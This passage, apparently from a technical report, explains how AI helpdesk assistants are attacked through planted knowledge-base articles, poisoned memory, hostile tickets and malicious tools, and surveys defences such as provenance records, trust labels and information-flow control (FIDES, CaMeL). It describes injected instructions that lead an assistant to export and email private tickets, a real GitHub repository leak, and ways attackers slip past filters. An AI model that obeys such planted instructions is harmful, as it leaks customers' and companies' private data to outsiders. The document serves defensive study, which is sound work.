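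Twenty characters are still enough to hold a card number, and many passwords are no longer than that. A short message can also give access to much more data than it contains, as the download links in the Copilot Cowork attack did. The operator would have to include the files behind such a link when measuring how much data is sent, or stop the assistant from creating links that work without a login.

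### Leaving outbound tools out of a session

Willison argues that removing the assistant's means of sending data out is generally the easiest way to prevent these attacks reliably. Dana's question about a sign-in error requires searching articles and reading a ticket, so the host program can start her session without the tools for exporting, emailing, commenting or opening outside pages. If she later asks for an email, the host program can add the mail tool. It chooses tools based on the task; in a stricter version, it also takes into account what the assistant has already read.

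The operator has to check that the tools are gone. Rovo's web search setting appeared to remove web access, but it left in place the tool that could send data out. Even with every web tool removed, data can still leave through what the chat program displays, as SearchLeak showed, so that program needs its own restrictions.

Many helpdesk tasks require sending data out, though. When Dana types "summarise ticket 4711 and email the customer", the assistant has to read text that an outsider wrote and then send a message to an outsider. The host program can't remove the mail tool from that session without making the task impossible.

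## Judging the trust and age of a source

If the host program can't remove the mail tool, it can restrict the tool once the assistant has read something an attacker might have written. This requires a record of where each passage in the context came from. The record has to come from outside the text, because the attacker's article and a staff article on the same sign-in error can read exactly alike.

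### Who could have written it

A source trust level is a label saying who could have written or changed a piece of retrieved content. If Writers(*d*) is everyone who could have put text into document *d* since somebody last reviewed it, then

$$\text{Trust}(d) = \min_{w \in \text{Writers}(d)} \text{Trust}(w)$$

so a document gets the level of its least trusted possible writer. A wiki page that any customer may edit gets the customers' level, even if a staff member started it. The operator can do better only if the wiki keeps a reliable history of who wrote the current version.

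The trust level doesn't measure whether text is true, relevant or secret. A community post may describe the right fix, and a reviewed article may be wrong because the product changed last month. The planted article is highly relevant to Dana's question because the attacker made it so. Secrecy is easy to confuse with trust. A customer's ticket may contain a password, so few people should read it, but an outsider still wrote it. A system that labels only sensitive data would treat a community post as harmless because it contains nothing secret.

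A workable scale for the helpdesk has five levels:

| Level | Source | Who could have written the text |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Reviewed article | A staff author, with a second staff member approving this version |
| 3 | Staff draft | Any one member of staff |
| 2 | Customer ticket | Anyone with a customer account |
| 1 | Community post | Any member of the public who registers |
| 0 | Web page | Whoever controls the site when the assistant opens it |

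The order of the bottom three is debatable. An emailed ticket, whose sender may be forged, deserves no more trust than a community post. The most important boundary is between staff drafts and customer tickets, because every writer above it is an employee whom the company can identify and dismiss. The finer levels are mainly useful for ranking search results and deciding what to review first.

One document can contain text at several levels of trust. In ticket 4711, the helpdesk fills in the contact field, the customer writes the description, and Dana's colleagues add internal notes. A reviewed article may have public comments underneath. The index should label each part separately or give the whole document the lowest level of any part.

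### What to record when a document arrives

The level has to rest on a provenance record, which the import program creates when a document enters the index. For the planted article it would look like this:

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Author | A community account | Sets the trust level |
| Route | Public posting form | Exposes a post that uses a staff member's name but came in from outside |
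| Time added | Two days ago | Shows how long people have had to notice a problem |
| Last change | Two days ago | Reveals later edits |
| Reviewer | None | Shows whether anyone approved the text |

A hash is worth adding because it limits the reviewer's approval to one version of the text. It is a short value computed from the text, and it changes if anyone alters a single character.

The import program must take a document's trust and age from the author's login and the program's own clock, never from the document itself. An attacker can easily write "approved by the support team this morning" at the top of an article. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026), a critique of defences against planted documents, describes published attacks that do much the same. One adds signs of authority and timestamps to its false text, and another includes a claim that the latest data confirm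 its false text.

The record then has to reach each passage that the model reads.

1. The import program stores the article and its record under one identifier.
2. The indexing program splits the article into passages and attaches the identifier to each.
3. The search tool returns the matching passages with their identifiers.
4. The host program looks up the record and keeps the level next to the passage, outside the model's context, where injected text can't alter it.

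If an identifier matches no record, the host should assume the lowest trust level. Otherwise any bug that drops records would help an attacker. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which tracks where the arguments of tool calls come from, treats an unknown source as adversarial.

The search tool can also use the level for ranking. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each passage's similarity to the question by a weight for the reliability of its source. With a weight of 0.6 for community posts and 1 for reviewed articles, a passage planted in a community post with a similarity of 0.9 would score 0.54 and rank below a reviewed passage with a similarity of 0.7. This makes the assistant less likely to read the planted passage, but only when a reviewed article also matches the question, so an attacker can pick an obscure error that the staff have never written about.

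### How the record gets lost

Suppose a support worker pastes a useful community post into a staff draft. The draft gets level 3 because its author is an employee, even though an outsider wrote most of it. The software can't reliably detect this. The company can ask staff to name their sources, and a reviewer who reads the finished article can properly raise its level, because a person has then checked the text.

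Summaries lose the record of where text came from in a similar way. If the assistant condenses ten search results into an internal note on a ticket, the ticket system lists the assistant, or Dana, as the author. If one of the ten was the planted article, its instruction may survive in the note. The note should therefore get the lowest trust level of anything the model had read when it wrote the note. A model can't raise that level by rewriting the text, since an injected instruction can control what it writes.

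Saved memory makes the problem last longer. Some assistants store facts such as "for this sign-in error, send the vendor an export of recent tickets". In a later session, that line looks like the assistant's own knowledge, and the article it came from may be gone. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists three attacks, AgentPoison, MemoryGraft and MINJA, that plant records in an assistant's memory to affect what it later retrieves, plans or does. Memory entries need the same record as documents, plus the identifiers of the passages they came from.

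If the host keeps these links, it can also detect some roundabout attacks. *Agent-Sentry* counts the consecutive untrusted retrievals that contributed to a value before it reached a tool call. For example, a community post might direct the assistant to a second post that supplies the email address. The count is then two, which the system treats as a sign that someone is trying to hide an instruction's origin.

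### Experiments with poisoned knowledge bases

Most experiments on planted documents build on an attack called PoisonedRAG, which adds a few passages to a knowledge base so that the model gives a chosen wrong answer to a chosen question. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved text.) Five passages per question mislead an undefended system about nine times in ten.

The clearest test of provenance comes from Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, a defence for government information services. An early version required a valid digital signature on each document and looked for contradictions between new documents and existing ones. Patil ran 200 questions against 500 passages, with these attack success rates:

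| Attacker | No defence | Signature check alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Forger | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Insider with a valid signature | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Insider who also fakes supporting documents | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.0% |

The signature check stopped everyone who lacked a signature but, as expected, made no difference to insiders who had one, since checking who wrote a document can't detect a permitted writer who lies. The full system caught the insiders' new documents by comparing contents, but the knowledge base was tiny, and the comparison relies on most of the existing documents being trustworthy. When at least a tenth of them were already malicious, 12.9% of attacks succeeded. Patil also concedes that most government documents have no signatures to check. A helpdesk is better placed to verify who wrote a document, because it controls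 the login of everyone who can post.

Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, used 2.68 million passages and the original PoisonedRAG texts for 100 questions. Their defence screens documents for suspicious patterns, ranks the rest by trust and then has three language models vote on the answer. The trust score is

$$\text{trust} = 0.45\,\text{provenance} + 0.35\,\text{consistency} + 0.20\,\text{relevance}$$

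where consistency measures how much vocabulary a passage shares with the other retrieved passages. Attack success fell from 79% to 1%. The researchers then left out the copy of the question that PoisonedRAG puts at the start of each malicious passage and gave the passages ordinary titles. The screening step now missed all 500 of them, and attacks succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% with no defence at all.

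The provenance score failed to prevent this even though Mohanty and colleagues had tagged the malicious passages as poisoned. Those passages got a provenance of 0.1 and ordinary ones got 0.5, which gave every honest passage 0.18 more points of trust. The researchers call this tagging unrealistic, because a system that could already tag malicious documents would hardly need the defence. The consistency term favoured the malicious passages once there were enough of them, because they resembled one another and so appeared to confirm each other. The system then discarded honest passages as outliers. The helpdesk attacker could exploit such a score by posting the same advice from several accounts.

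Kumar and Sahaym show that testing with malicious passages that copy the question distorts much of this research. Of 21 published evaluations, at least 8 used passages that contained the question word for word, and 12 didn't report how many honest documents the defence would block at its chosen setting. RAGuard, a content filter, missed 19.1% of PoisonedRAG's passages when they included the question and 76.3% when it was deleted.

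The researchers had to invent the sources for their experiments and gave the malicious documents sources of their own, so the source label alone distinguished malicious from honest documents perfectly. They therefore exclude any result that used the label from their evidence of detection. Real sources can contain both kinds of document. If a community section holds 3,000 posts and one is planted, treating the community label as proof of an attack would produce 2,999 false accusations. The label is better suited to limiting what the assistant may do after reading any post in that section.

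### False answers and misused tools

All three studies are about false answers or about filters that admit malicious passages, and none measured whether a model misused a tool. Kumar and Sahaym included passages with injected instructions, but they scored whether the passages got past the filters, not what a model with tools then did. In *TRIS*, Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) also did not measure tool misuse. Their content filter reduced attack success on one set of questions from 67% to 3%, but they state that their malicious texts encode "a false fact, not an instruction".

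The difference affects how much of each result applies to Dana's helpdesk. To change an answer, a planted passage usually has to outweigh honest passages on the same question. An injected instruction may need only one passage, because no honest article discusses whether to export tickets to a stranger. For the same reason, checks for contradiction or agreement have little to compare it with. A fact-checker would probably pass the planted article too, since its advice on the sign-in error is mostly sound.

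Signature checks should carry over better, since they don't depend on the content. If the index rejects an unsigned article, the assistant can't retrieve its instructions or its false claims. This is an inference from the design and needs testing with working tools. Xu and colleagues also call for tests of whether planted content triggers an action in a later session.

### What age adds

A planted document is often new when it does damage, so people have had little time to notice it. A document's age is therefore a rough measure of how much scrutiny it has had. Age is a poor measure for an article about a rare error, which can sit in the index for a year without anyone reading it.

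Some invented figures show how much weight it can bear. Suppose one in 10,000 retrieved passages comes from a planted article, 80% of those planted passages are less than a week old, and only 2% of honest ones are. The chance that a new passage is planted is then

$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.8}{0.0001 \times 0.8 + 0.9999 \times 0.02} \approx 0.4\%$$

About 1 in 250 new passages is dishonest, which is about 40 times the rate for all passages, so newness is a useful warning. But an operator who blocked every new passage would mostly block good advice.

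A rule based on age alone can hide an urgent notice while it is needed. Suppose the login service fails at 9:00, and at 9:10 an engineer publishes a notice telling support workers not to reset passwords. The notice is the most useful document in the index, but the rule would hide it because it is also the newest. With the full record, the host can confirm that a staff member published the notice through the internal status tool, and the assistant can use it immediately. If the company requires a second person's approval, a colleague can give it in a minute because the notice is short.

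An article that is two years old but was edited yesterday can look safer than it is, because it was added long ago and its old approval may still be on file. The host should judge its age by the last change and give the new text the editor's trust level until somebody reviews it. Patil tested an attack in which an insider replaced 20 existing documents with copies that each had one number changed, such as 1788 to 1789. The early version of RAGShield, which compared only new documents with the rest, detected none of the replacements, and 17.5% of attacks succeeded. Storing a hash of each approved document would have revealed every edit. But with this method, correcting a typo also cancels the approval, so the review tool should show the reviewer only what changed.

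If the assistant distrusts posts for their first week, an attacker can publish the article and wait eight days. The host should never raise a trust level as a post ages, because even after a year the planted article is still an unreviewed post by a member of the public. If the attacker instead posts harmless text and adds the instruction later, the host can detect the edit from the time of last change.

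A stolen staff account is the hardest of these cases because every field in the record is accurate except the author's identity. A signature check doesn't help, as with the insiders in Patil's test, and a good reputation can make things worse. Kumar and Sahaym simulated a system that scores each source by its confirmed good and bad documents. A source with a long good record kept a better than neutral score until reviewers had confirmed 19 malicious documents in a row if the system initially assumed that 34% of documents are malicious, or 3 if it assumed 5%. Even three would be too many if the thief needs only one malicious article to work once. If level 4 articles require a second person's approval, the thief has to steal two accounts or fool a colleague, but a draft from the stolen account would still get level 3.

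### Review, waiting periods and alerts

The helpdesk can use the same records to keep a planted article out of the index. Of the 135 studies that Xu and colleagues surveyed, 42 describe attacks that start by planting content in the knowledge base, but only 4 describe defences that mainly work there.

Review before indexing means a person approves each document before the assistant can retrieve it. A reviewer would probably have rejected the planted article because of its paragraph addressed to AI assistants, but a more careful attacker would present the export as an ordinary troubleshooting step. Reviewers also need to read the plain text that the indexing program extracts, since white text on a white page is invisible in a browser. Reviewing 200 community posts a week at three minutes each would take ten hours. A less time-consuming arrangement leaves the community section open to human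 readers but lets the assistant search only posts that staff have approved.

A waiting period keeps new posts out of the assistant's index for a set time. Dana asked her question two days after the attacker posted the article, so a seven-day wait would have prevented that theft. The value of a waiting period depends on somebody reading the post in the meantime. If there is a 10% chance each day that a reader reports it, the chance of a report is about 52% within seven days and 96% within 30 days. If readers can't see the instruction, waiting achieves almost nothing. The period should restart after every edit, and staff notices should be exempt so that outage warnings aren't delayed.

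Alerts on unusual changes can catch some of what remains. Palo Alto Networks' *Unusual AI Knowledge Base Modification* describes an alert that companies can already use. The alert uses 30 days of cloud activity as a baseline and warns when an account that doesn't normally work with knowledge bases modifies one. Its default severity is low, rising to medium if the account also adds a new type of data source. It could reveal a thief using the credentials of an engineer from another department. It would probably miss the planted article, because community posts normally enter the index through an import program that changes the knowledge base every day. It could also miss the misuse of a stolen account if the owner's job is writing help articles.

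A helpdesk can add alerts for its own content, such as several new accounts posting about the same error in one day, or a change to a reviewed article made outside the editing tool. The later version of Patil's system does something similar for official figures, flagging a tax allowance that changes outside the government's usual update schedule. An alert can also combine a document's trust and age with what the assistant does after citing it.

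When staff do find a planted article, they have to delete it along with the summaries, memory entries and saved answers that drew on it. Mohanty and colleagues point out that a stored answer based on a malicious document remains after the document is deleted. The helpdesk has to use the identifiers in its records to find this stored material.

Customer tickets can't go through any such delay, because support workers need the assistant to read them within minutes of arrival, and outsiders always write them. For tickets, emails and live web pages, the system can't use the trust level to keep the text from the model, so it has to use it to restrict what the assistant does next.

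## Blocking outbound actions after untrusted content is read

Dana's assistant often has to send an email after reading a ticket, so the operator can't ban email at that point. A more precise rule depends on whether an outsider's text could have influenced the decision to send each email, and whether the recipient is already allowed to read its contents. Information-flow control is an established way to track both.

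### Two labels on every piece of data

Software labels each piece of data the assistant reads, copies the labels to anything the assistant derives from that data, and checks the labels before each tool call. Like source trust levels, the labels stay outside the model's context.

An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label specifies who may read it. *SPA* (2026) traces confidentiality labels to the classic Bell–LaPadula security model, in which sensitive data must not flow to anyone without the right to receive it, and integrity labels to the Biba model, in which unreliable data must not influence actions that need reliable input. The helpdesk can derive its integrity labels from the trust levels described above by treating text that only staff could have written as trusted and everything else as untrusted.

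The two labels are independent, so all four combinations occur:

| | Anyone may read it | Only some people may read it |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusted** | Reviewed help article | Colleague's internal note on a ticket |
| **Untrusted** | Community post | Customer's description of a problem |

When the assistant combines data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind. If *z* is derived from *x* and *y*, then

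$$\text{Trusted}(z) = \text{Trusted}(x) \land \text{Trusted}(y)$$

$$\text{Readers}(z) = \text{Readers}(x) \cap \text{Readers}(y)$$

One untrusted input makes the result untrusted, and only people who may read both inputs may read the result.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an assistant to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to know the figures yet, has emailed Alex a question. Only Alex and the sender may read each email. Once the assistant has read both, only Alex may read what it writes, so the software won't let it reply to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco in on the sales email, the assistant could send the reply.

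A language model can use any part of its context in any part of its output, and the software can't reliably determine which parts it used. The software therefore gives everything the model writes, including a reply to Marco that doesn't mention sales, the combined label of everything in the context. This context label can only get stricter as the assistant reads more.

### Two policies and a rule that combines them

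*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft research system that enforces policies on these labels. A follow-up from the same group, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), gives names to the two main policies.

The trusted-action policy covers consequential calls, such as issuing a refund or deleting a file. A call may run only if the model decided on it in a trusted context, which means it had read nothing untrusted:

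$$\text{Run}(c) \Rightarrow \text{Trusted}(\text{context})$$

The permitted-flow policy covers calls that send data *d* to a set of recipients. Every recipient must already have the right to read the data:

$$\text{Run}(c) \Rightarrow \text{Recipients}(c) \subseteq \text{Readers}(d)$$

Permitted flow alone ensures only that an email contains nothing its recipients weren't allowed to read. An injected instruction can still cause the assistant to send one. Requiring both policies for every email would be very safe, but Dana's assistant could then never answer a ticket after reading it, or share a file with someone new at Dana's request.

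For most sending tools, FIDES therefore accepts a call that satisfies either policy:

| Context | Recipients may already read the data | A recipient may not yet read the data |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusted** | Runs | Runs, because Dana is assumed to intend it |
| **Untrusted** | Runs | Refused |

Under this rule, only a trusted context may let more people read a piece of data. Security researchers call this robust declassification, where "declassification" means letting more people read data and "robust" means an attacker can't cause it. For example, the assistant may send a private file to a new contractor if Dana asks it to, but not if the instruction comes from a community post.

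### The helpdesk attack, label by label

Suppose the helpdesk's exports run with Dana's own rights and no cap. The operator treats an export to Dana's private folder as a form of reading, and applies the combined rule to email. The attack then goes as follows:

| Event | Label of the new data | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Dana asks about the sign-in error | Trusted; anyone may read | Trusted; anyone may read |
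| The search returns a reviewed article | Trusted; anyone may read | Trusted; anyone may read |
| The search also returns the planted article | Untrusted; anyone may read | Untrusted; anyone may read |
| The model obeys it and exports 900 tickets | Untrusted; only Dana and the administrators may read | Untrusted; only Dana and the administrators may read |

Each ticket has other readers, such as the customer who wrote it, but only Dana and the administrators may read all 900. The model now proposes to email the file to the attacker. The context is untrusted and the attacker isn't a permitted reader, so the software blocks the email.

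Rewording the article wouldn't help the attacker, because it wouldn't change who wrote the article or who may read the tickets. In the formula for expected loss, *p*<sub>allow</sub> is zero for this theft if the labels are right and the software checks every route by which data can leave.

The operator could also treat the export as a consequential action, so that the software would block it one step earlier. But Dana could no longer export anything through the assistant after it had read a ticket.

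### A harmless request that the rule blocks

Dana types "summarise ticket 4711 and email the customer". The ticket contains the customer's description and a colleague's internal note, which mentions that the customer is behind with payments. Once the model has read the whole ticket, its context is untrusted, and only staff may read it. The model writes a summary that doesn't mention payments, but the software still refuses to send the email because it can't establish that the note didn't influence the summary.

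Finer labels solve this case. If the ticket tool returns only the description and the public replies, the customer is allowed to read everything in the context, so the email can go out. But if the assistant also looks up how a colleague fixed the same error for another customer, the software will block the email again.

Blocking consequential actions causes more trouble, because it can stop the assistant from doing what the user asked. If Dana asks the assistant to fix the customer's sign-in problem, it has to read the ticket first. Reading the ticket makes the context untrusted, so the software refuses to reset the customer's session. Under these rules, an assistant that reads tickets directly can do little except answer questions and write to people who could already read its sources.

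### Keeping untrusted text away from the main model

FIDES recovers much of the lost usefulness by not showing untrusted text to the model that chooses the tool calls. It builds on the Dual LLM pattern, a design that Willison proposed in 2023. For Dana's email request, it would work like this:

1. The main model proposes to read ticket 4711.
2. The host program checks the label of each field in the result. It leaves trusted fields visible, such as the contact address that the helpdesk filled in. It stores the customer's description in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name.
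3. The main model asks a separate model to summarise that variable. This quarantined model has no tools, so an injected instruction can distort the summary but can't trigger an action.
4. The host stores the summary in a second variable, labelled untrusted.
5. The main model proposes an email to the contact address, with the second variable as the body. The host fills in the text and sends it.

The main model has read nothing untrusted, so its context is still trusted and the combined rule allows the email. In the original attack, the main model would never have read the planted paragraph.

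A trusted context is enough to satisfy the combined rule, which then doesn't check who may read the summary. If the quarantined model had also received the internal note, the email could tell the customer about the late payments, and the software would treat this as what Dana intended. An operator can require both policies for customer replies. This would also stop the earlier leak, in which an attacker's ticket gets the assistant to include details from two other customers' tickets in its summary. No customer may read all three tickets, so the summary could not go to the attacker.

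The recipient needs its own check, because the main model might use the quarantined model to look up the reply address and get the attacker's address instead. Costa and colleagues' design can require the recipient's address to come from a trusted source without restricting the message body, much as ToolFence does.

Some tasks require the main model to use information from the untrusted text. For example, Dana might say "if ticket 4711 is about signing in, reset the customer's session". The host can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no, and then show that answer to the main model. A yes or no carries one bit and a choice from eight fixed categories carries three, both too little to contain an instruction. FIDES includes the type of answer in the label, so a policy can accept a yes or no from an untrusted source while rejecting free text.

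This limits the attacker to choosing between actions that Dana has already described, but it doesn't ensure that the choice is correct. If Dana says "refund the customer if they were overcharged", a dishonest customer only needs to change one yes-or-no answer to get the money.

When a short answer isn't enough, the main model can open the variable and read the full text. The context then becomes untrusted, and the restrictions apply from that point on.

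### Fixing the plan in advance

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, uses the same division between two models but commits to a plan before reading anything. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. The main model receives only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For Dana's request, it might write:

```
ticket = read_ticket(4711)
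summary = ask_isolated_model("Summarise this", ticket.description)
send_email(ticket.contact, summary)
```

An ordinary program called an interpreter then runs these lines. It records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs a small policy function that can refuse the call based on the tool, its arguments or their history. An injected instruction in the description can change what `summary` contains, but it can't add a fourth line.

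The plan may include conditions, such as resetting the session only if the ticket is about signing in. But Kolluri and colleagues point out that the main model can't work out new steps from what a tool returns. If the remedy depends on an unread help article, CaMeL can't follow the article's steps unless the plan anticipated them. FIDES can open the article and continue under tighter restrictions.

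Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces an assistant's usefulness. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) states that it stops nearly all attacks on AgentDojo with comparable task performance. But in the ToolFence comparison described earlier, CaMeL completed about a third fewer ordinary tasks than the unprotected assistant. That loss is consistent with CaMeL's design, because a fixed plan fails whenever something unexpected happens during a task.

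CaMeL detects a forbidden call only when the program reaches it, possibly after many resource-intensive steps. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before it runs. It converts the program into a diagram of all the paths it could take and tests rules such as "never send a direct message to a recipient from an untrusted source" on every path. If a rule fails, the main model receives a description of the failing path and can write a new program. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

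### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals, set in an office suite, a travel service, a bank and the chat program Slack. AgentDojo has no labels, so they added them. They marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, and they counted an email's sender and recipients as its readers.

They assigned one of three rules to each tool that could do harm:

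| Rule | Condition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted action | The model chose the call in a trusted context | Send money, delete a file, share a file, book a hotel |
| Either policy | Every recipient may read the data and the message contains no untrusted link, or the context is trusted | Send an email, post in a Slack channel |
| Both policies | Every recipient may read the data, there is no untrusted link, and the context is trusted | Add people to a calendar event |

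The attack text was a fixed template that used knowledge of the available tools. With GPT-4o as the model, it succeeded 152 times against an ordinary assistant. FIDES with its policy checks off reduced this to 21, about the same as a defence that hides unneeded tools from the model. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either FIDES or the ordinary assistant. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers examined them and found no real injection. In one Slack scenario, for example, AgentDojo scores an attack as successful when the model proposes a call, even if the policy then blocks it.

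Zero successful attacks with one fixed template is stronger evidence for these checks than it would be for a trained defence, because the checks don't depend on wording. But the researchers labelled the data knowing where all the attacks were. The result shows that correct labels and suitable policies stop these attacks, but not that a helpdesk would label its data correctly.

The cost is in completed tasks. The following figures are for OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, with no attack under way:

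| Assistant | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% | 84.0% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% | 44.4% |
| FIDES, with checks | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% | 60.8% |

Adding label checks to an ordinary assistant almost halved the number of tasks it completed. Using variables and the quarantined model recovered about 16 percentage points. The gain was only 8 points with GPT-4o, because it often confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. Both models are old, and current ones would probably handle variables better.

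Even a better model can't complete every task, because some tasks conflict with the policy itself. In about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks, the right tool calls depend on what the assistant reads, compared with 10% or fewer in the other two settings. Many banking tasks ask the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the software refuses the payment, as designed. Helpdesk work is more like these tasks than like summarising a mailbox.

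Hiding data can also lead to bad decisions that don't violate the policy. In one banking task, the assistant has to change the user's password if there is a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the untrusted transaction descriptions and showed the amounts and dates. GPT-4o classified a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without reading what the payment was for. The policy allowed this because the model had read only trusted data.

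Kolluri and colleagues attribute part of the lost usefulness to models not being given the rules. Their system, Prudentia, gives the model the current context label and each tool's policy, and requires it to explain why it needs a variable before opening it. On AgentDojo, this raised task completion without human approval by up to 9% over FIDES. The researchers also argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to label checks, because an unprotected assistant that runs every call is comparable to one whose user approves every call.

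### What the guarantee covers

Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Suppose two versions of the helpdesk's data, *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub>, differ only in their secrets, so that they look the same to an outsider. If *g* is the combined effect of the tool calls that ran, then

$$d_1 =_{\text{public}} d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_{\text{public}} g(d_2)$$

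The two versions would look the same to the outsider after those calls, so the calls copied no secret into public view. The combined rule makes deliberate exceptions for messages that the model decides to send in a trusted context.

The property doesn't cover which calls the assistant chooses to make. Suppose Dana asks the assistant to send a standard survey to a customer unless the internal notes mention a dispute. The survey contains no secrets, but a customer who doesn't receive it can guess that there is a dispute. Costa and colleagues call this an indirect flow, and they accept it because blocking all such flows would forbid almost any public action after the assistant had read something private. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) warns that leaks through an assistant's choices can be made efficient enough to reveal more than one bit. The property also doesn't cover leaks through timing or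 message length.

FIDES also does not prevent manipulated text. A planted article can still lead the assistant to give Dana a wrong answer, or the quarantined model to write a false summary. By default, FIDES does not treat the final answer as a consequential action, so it would need a separate check on images and links that send data out when the chat program displays them. Microsoft suggests treating a link to any unapproved site as a public channel, which brings it under the permitted-flow policy.

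The proof assumes that the user, the operator's instructions, the main model and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, and that the labels are correct. It also assumes that the model is deterministic, always producing the same output for the same input, though real models usually vary. The guarantee depends on all of these assumptions. For example, if an import program labels a community post as staff text, the software will apply the rule for staff text to that post.

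### The GitHub attack and Microsoft's 2026 releases

In May 2025, the researchers Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner demonstrated an attack on assistants connected to GitHub, where programmers store code in public or private repositories. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how they filed an issue, or ticket, in a public repository. In it, they complained that the project's author was not widely recognised and told the assistant to read files from all the author's repositories. The assistant had access to the private ones and leaked information from them.

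Microsoft uses a version of this attack to explain its new software. Reading a stranger's issue in a public repository makes the assistant's context untrusted, and reading a file from a private repository makes it private. Once the context is both untrusted and private, the policy forbids the assistant from posting in public. An assistant that works only with public repositories, or only with private ones, can continue without interruption.

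In May 2026, Microsoft added experimental support for FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building assistants. Microsoft's announcement, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), describes a related attack in which a bug report tells the assistant to read a file of secret keys and post the contents as a comment. The developer has set the comment tool to accept only public data and the file-writing tool to refuse to run in an untrusted context. The model follows the bug report's instructions and reads the keys, which the software allows. Reading them makes the context private, so the software blocks the comment. It would also block an attempt to overwrite a file. By default, Agent Framework also puts untrusted text in variables, so the main model wouldn't read the bug report directly.

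Microsoft and GitHub have also added labels to the tool server that connects assistants to GitHub. The definitions on pkg.go.dev, a documentation site for program code, include these:

| Data | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| File in a public repository | Untrusted | Public |
| File in a private repository | Trusted | Private |
| Issue in a public repository | Untrusted | Public |
| Issue in a private repository | Untrusted | Private |
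| Security alert | Untrusted | Private |

Files in a private repository are trusted because only approved collaborators can change them. Microsoft's article also describes issues in private repositories as trusted, but GitHub's definitions classify the text of every issue as something an attacker could control. GitHub's choice is safer because a collaborator can paste an outsider's message into a private issue.

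If a search returns issues from several repositories, the whole result gets one label, and a single private repository makes it private. According to the documentation, once the issues are in the model's context together, the assistant can copy them anywhere together. Separate labels would wrongly suggest that the public issues were still safe to publish.

The labels have no effect until an assistant enforces them. GitHub Copilot CLI, a programming assistant that runs in a text terminal, has an experimental setting that makes it keep a context label and check it before calls to selected GitHub tools. It doesn't yet cover all GitHub tools or support tool servers from other suppliers, so a ticket system connected to it would be unprotected. For other servers, Microsoft has released a gateway that labels tool results as they pass through. For each tool, somebody has to write a policy or choose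 a ready-made one, and write a function that labels the tool's results.

GitHub's automated workflows instead use integrity labels to remove content below a minimum trust level before the model reads anything. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, by GitHub Next, explains that a project's maintainers can set this minimum. For example, they can let a workflow that rewrites code read only text they have already merged. Filtering is simpler than restricting actions afterwards, but a workflow that sorts bug reports has to read what strangers write, so its minimum must be lower. The workflows also track which data is private but don't yet prevent it from leaking.

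### Missing labels and labels that spread

A developer has to label every source of data, and it's easy to miss one. Microsoft warned in its May announcement that Agent Framework treated a tool without labels as trusted and public, the most permissive combination. If the helpdesk's developer had forgotten to label the article search, the planted article would have counted as trusted, and the trusted-action policy would have let it trigger any action.

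The default in Microsoft's current documentation is safer, because it treats results from an unlabelled tool as untrusted, though still public. Forgetting to label an article search would then do little harm. But an unlabelled ticket tool would still be dangerous, because customers' tickets would count as public and a limit on confidentiality alone wouldn't stop the assistant from posting them. A developer can change the default to private. A trial mode also tracks labels without blocking anything, but somebody has to check the labels to find a wrong one.

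Labels can also spread too far. Microsoft acknowledges that one untrusted item makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes it. If Dana's assistant reads a community post directly at nine o'clock and she keeps the same chat open all day, it still can't issue a refund at four. The helpdesk can start a new session for each ticket, provided anything carried over keeps its label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the extreme case label explosion, where every piece of data ends up with every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. It suggests replacing fixed labels with estimates of how much each output reveals about each input. This would block fewer harmless calls, but a wrong estimate could let a secret through.

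Tracking can also miss connections. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai and Wen (2026) argue that it has to follow text that a model has reworded, text that merely influenced a decision, and text saved in memory for a later session. They tested their tool, NeuroTaint, on 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks, and it detected flows from sources to dangerous actions substantially better than a baseline modelled on FIDES. But NeuroTaint analyses records after the assistant has run, so it can help investigators find a leak but not prevent one.

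### When the attacker supplies the tool

*A2M* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence modelled on FIDES against a stronger attacker, who publishes a malicious tool for assistants to use. The attacker first adjusts the tool's name and description until an assistant is likely to choose it. The attacker then studies the assistant's behaviour and rewrites the text the tool returns until the assistant does what the attacker wants.

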